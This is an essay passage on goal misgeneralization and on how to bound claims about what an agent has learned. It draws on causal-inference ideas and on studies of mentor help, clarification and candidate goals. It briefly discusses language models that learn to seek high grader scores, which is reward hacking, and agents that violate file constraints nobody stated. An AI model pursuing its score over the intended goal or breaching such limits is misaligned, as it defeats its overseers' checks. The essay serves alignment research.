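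Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and proposed one that does better, particularly in large environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) avoids regret and favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. This could work poorly for finding wrong goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner never gets cheese that lies off its route, so a search for levels that are sometimes solved would skip a maze with the cheese there.

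If regret is the gap between a language model's score from its grader and the best possible score, then a model that seeks high scores and gets them has no regret anywhere, so the search cannot expose that goal.

### Leaving the gap out of the claim

Sometimes designers cannot produce the missing situations, or cannot reward them correctly. Statisticians who can't run a new trial have the same problem, and one solution is to answer a narrower question. Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, credit Crump and colleagues, among others, with proposing to estimate the effect only where overlap is good. For instance, a researcher might drop everyone whose estimated chance of treatment was below 10% or above 90%.

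In the hospital that operated on all twelve critical patients, narrowing the claim leaves the eight others, for whom transplants made no difference. The claim then covers only 40% of the population, but it requires no guess about the rest.

Restricting an agent's deployment is the equivalent of narrowing a claim. The designers could use the mouse only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, where its training data were sufficient. If a grader scored every training episode of a language model, the developers could use the model only for work that something still checks.

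Trimming a data set is easier than restricting an agent, because the researcher can see which patients remain. A deployed agent needs a separate check to detect when it has left the permitted region, and this check can only use features that somebody thought to list. The region may also change after deployment, for example when a sensor fails.

### Handing over the unfamiliar decisions

Researchers can also change the intervention they study. In 2019 the statistician Edward Kennedy proposed asking what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment were multiplied by some number $\delta$. A patient whose probability of treatment was $\pi$ would then have a probability of

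$$\frac{\delta \pi}{\delta \pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

With $\delta = 2$, a probability of 50% becomes 67% and 1% becomes about 2%, but 0% and 100% stay the same. Doctors' decisions therefore don't change for patients they would always or never treat. The question makes sense without positivity, because answering it never requires the outcome of a treatment that a patient had no chance of receiving.

An agent can do something similar by acting on its own in familiar situations and leaving the others to a person. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun with an expert agent in place of the person. They trained the first agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and the expert with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent in levels with randomly placed coins and let it ask the expert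 for an action whenever it was uncertain.

Asking for help always improved on acting alone, however the researchers measured the agent's uncertainty. But when they measured it from the agent's probabilities for each action, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, because its goal was to keep going right and it was confident about doing so. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came before the agent passed the coin.

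The researchers also tried a detector for unusual inputs, which did about as well as asking at random. To see how much better a method could be, they trained a policy in the test levels to decide when to ask. With access to the screen image, this policy asked in 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never otherwise. With access only to the agent's internal activity, it learned to ask near ledges instead, and it asked less often when a coin was visible (6.1%) than when none was (13.4%).

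Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably did not represent the coin at all. If so, the missing variation that let the agent learn the wrong goal also kept it from learning to track the coin, since it could succeed in training without doing so. A detector that relies on the agent's internal activity may then miss a change in the coin's position.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method did best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. A policy trained in the test environments usually made better decisions when its input included the agent's surroundings than when it included only the agent's internal activity.

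Guarantees exist for agents that ask for help, but they need another assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can learn to do well even if some mistakes are permanent, while asking a mentor less and less often. An earlier paper with a similar guarantee, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), assumes that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. This again raises the problem of measuring similarity. If two mazes count as similar because their walls match, an agent could copy the mentor's route to a corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

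Someone also has to be available to answer, and *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this is rarely true at the moment conditions change. The paper instead trains a group of controllers and uses their combined choice to correct any whose choices a faulty sensor has distorted. This is reasonable for a broken sensor, but it would not correct a wrong goal that all the controllers share, because their combined choice would reflect the same goal.

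### When language models ask for clarification

Language models can ask for help in words, but they too may fail to notice what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, both in full and in versions with some information missing or ambiguous. It tested five models in four software frameworks, in 20,160 runs.

| What was missing or ambiguous | Effect compared with full instructions |
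| --- | --- |
| The goal | Agents completed the task less often, by 57.2 points |
| The constraints, such as which files are off limits | Agents completed the task almost as often (2.1 points less) but respected the constraints less often, by 73.0 points |

Huang and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked for clarification had received the full instructions. Some unfinished work would have been completed, but most of the constraint violations would have remained. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when its goal is unclear, but it can finish the job without noticing that a constraint is missing, much as the CoinRun agent could run past the coin. Some of these violations were unavoidable because the constraint wasn't stated or implied anywhere.

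Telling a model to ask more questions may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They improved this by training models with rewards for asking when a query was ambiguous and for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. But those rewards require examples in which someone has already labelled the ambiguity.

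### Extrapolating under a stated assumption

If the claim has to cover the gap, we can only extrapolate and state what the extrapolation assumes. Suppose the mouse's average return is 0.95 when the cheese is one step from the corner and 0.90 when it is two steps away. A straight line through these measurements gives $2 \times 0.90 - 0.95 = 0.85$ at three steps. This estimate gives the first measurement a weight of $-1$, and a negative weight is a sign of extrapolation. If we allow only nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the best we can do is reuse the nearest measurement, 0.90.

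Arbour and colleagues put a price on negative weights instead of forbidding or ignoring them. For a target with characteristics $x^*$, and measurements with characteristics $X_i$, a simple version of their method chooses the weights $w_i$ that minimize

$$\Big\| \sum_i w_i X_i - x^* \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2 + \gamma \sum_{i:\, w_i < 0} |w_i|\, \|X_i\|.$$

The first term measures how far the weighted data are from the target. The second discourages large weights, which make the estimate noisy, and the third penalizes extrapolation. Any penalty makes the estimate worse if outcomes follow a straight line, but a moderate penalty can be best if they don't. The data aren't enough to tell whether outcomes follow a straight line in the gap, so the researchers recommend trying every value of $\gamma$, from zero up to the point where no negative weights remain, and reporting how the answer changes.

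They applied this to a trial of two drugs for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine. The trial had 1,271 participants but few Hispanic women with a history of using amphetamines and benzodiazepines. Without a penalty, these women were estimated to relapse less on methadone. As the penalty grew, the estimated difference shrank towards zero, and with some settings it changed sign. Which drug looks better for these women therefore depends on how much one trusts the straight line, which a single estimate would not have shown.

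*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) evaluates a new policy from logged decisions under a different assumption, that overlap holds for earlier observations even if it fails for current ones. Suppose doctors in intensive care always give a certain drug when blood pressure is very low, so the log contains no untreated patients at that pressure. Two hours earlier, many of these patients had the same readings as others whose pressure later stayed normal and who never received the drug. The method therefore calculates its weights from the earlier readings and combines those weights with a model that predicts the outcome from both sets of readings.

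The method is unbiased if the model's error depends only on the earlier readings and the treatment. Suppose the model's predictions for untreated patients are too optimistic by five points at every current blood pressure. The method can estimate that error from the untreated patients in the log and correct it. But if the predictions are too optimistic by five points at normal pressure and by twenty at very low pressure, the method can't estimate the larger error, because everyone in the log with very low pressure received the drug.

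In simulations that met this condition, the method's error stayed near zero over most of the range as overlap got worse, while the error of standard methods rose sharply. On real intensive care data, all the methods gave a success rate of about 95%. Almost every patient reached the target, so any difference between the methods would have been hard to detect.

*DOLCE* can help with actions that nobody tried in some situations, but not with situations that never arose, such as the cheese being off the dish, because earlier parts of the log don't contain them either.

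### Keeping several goals that fit

A learner can also avoid committing to one extrapolation by keeping several goals that fit the training data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this for classifiers. Imagine training photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn to recognize the animal or the background. The method works as follows:

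1. Train one network with two outputs, each of which must label the training photos correctly.
2. Show the network unlabelled photos from the setting where it will work, and train the two outputs to make statistically independent predictions on them. Training them simply to disagree would not be enough, because one output could then give the opposite of the other while relying on the same feature.
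3. Ask a person to label a few of the photos on which the outputs disagree most, such as a cow in a desert. Keep the output that gets more of them right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of birds, using a training set that showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. The method was right 82.4% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two networks trained separately got 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two with the same kind of labels raised this only to 36.0%. Both had probably learned the background, so neither was a good choice. In a related test, the method did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128.

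If the unlabelled photos also showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, nothing in them would separate the animal from the background. The method therefore still needs photos of the missing combinations, but it needs very few labels for them. This suits designers who can observe the deployment setting but can have people judge only a little of what happens there.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards. An algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person looked at an example of success under each and picked the coin. The agent trained a little more with the chosen reward, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 levels.

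| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Maximizes the reward that the person chose | 71.7% |

The third agent received no human answer and still improved, because in many levels it could both get the coin and reach the end. Averaging the two goals would work less well if they conflicted. A company, Aligned AI, owns the algorithm that produces the candidate goals and has not published it, so other researchers can't check how it found the right pair.

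A person asked about the intended goal can only choose among the candidates they are given. If the cheese is always on a dish and the candidates are the cheese and the corner, a person who picks the cheese has not ruled out the dish. Asking enough questions is easy, since ten yes-or-no questions can in principle separate about a thousand goals. It is harder to make sure that the intended goal is among the candidates.

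### Writing down what the evidence supports

Whichever remedy the designers choose, some goals will remain possible. An honest claim should list the goals the evidence rules out, the known goals that still fit, the situations the evidence covers, and the assumptions behind any claim about other situations. It should do this separately for the intended goal and the goal the agent has learned.

Take the mouse that trained in 10,000 mazes. The cheese was outside the corner in 100 of them and on a dish in all of them. Suppose the mouse then reached the cheese in all 256 test mazes that had it outside the corner and again on a dish.

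| | What the training data show about the reward | What the tests show about the mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals ruled out | Reaching the corner, because cheese elsewhere earned a reward | Always running to the corner |
| Known goals still compatible | Reaching the cheese, the dish or anything yellow | The same three |
| Situations covered | Grey floors and yellow cheese on a dish, with only 1% of mazes separating the cheese from the corner | Mazes from the program that generated the tests, with a failure rate below about 1.2% (95% confidence) |
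| Assumptions beyond them | The colour of the floor doesn't affect the reward | The mouse behaves the same way on floors of other colours |

The second row can only include goals somebody has thought of, so the claim should include who drew up the list and how. The last row should contain only assumptions the designers are prepared to defend, each with a test that could refute it. The designers could refute the assumption in the right-hand column by testing the mouse in a few mazes with blue floors. To check the one in the left-hand column, they would have to decide whether they want the mouse to treat blue floors differently.

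For a language model trained with accurate graders, the second row would have to include earning a high score, and the third would cover only graded episodes. If the developers have also tested the model by giving copies of it opposite beliefs about the grader, the result belongs in the right-hand column, with the model version and the tasks they used. Further training can change the model's goal, so they would have to repeat the test before making the same claim about a later version.
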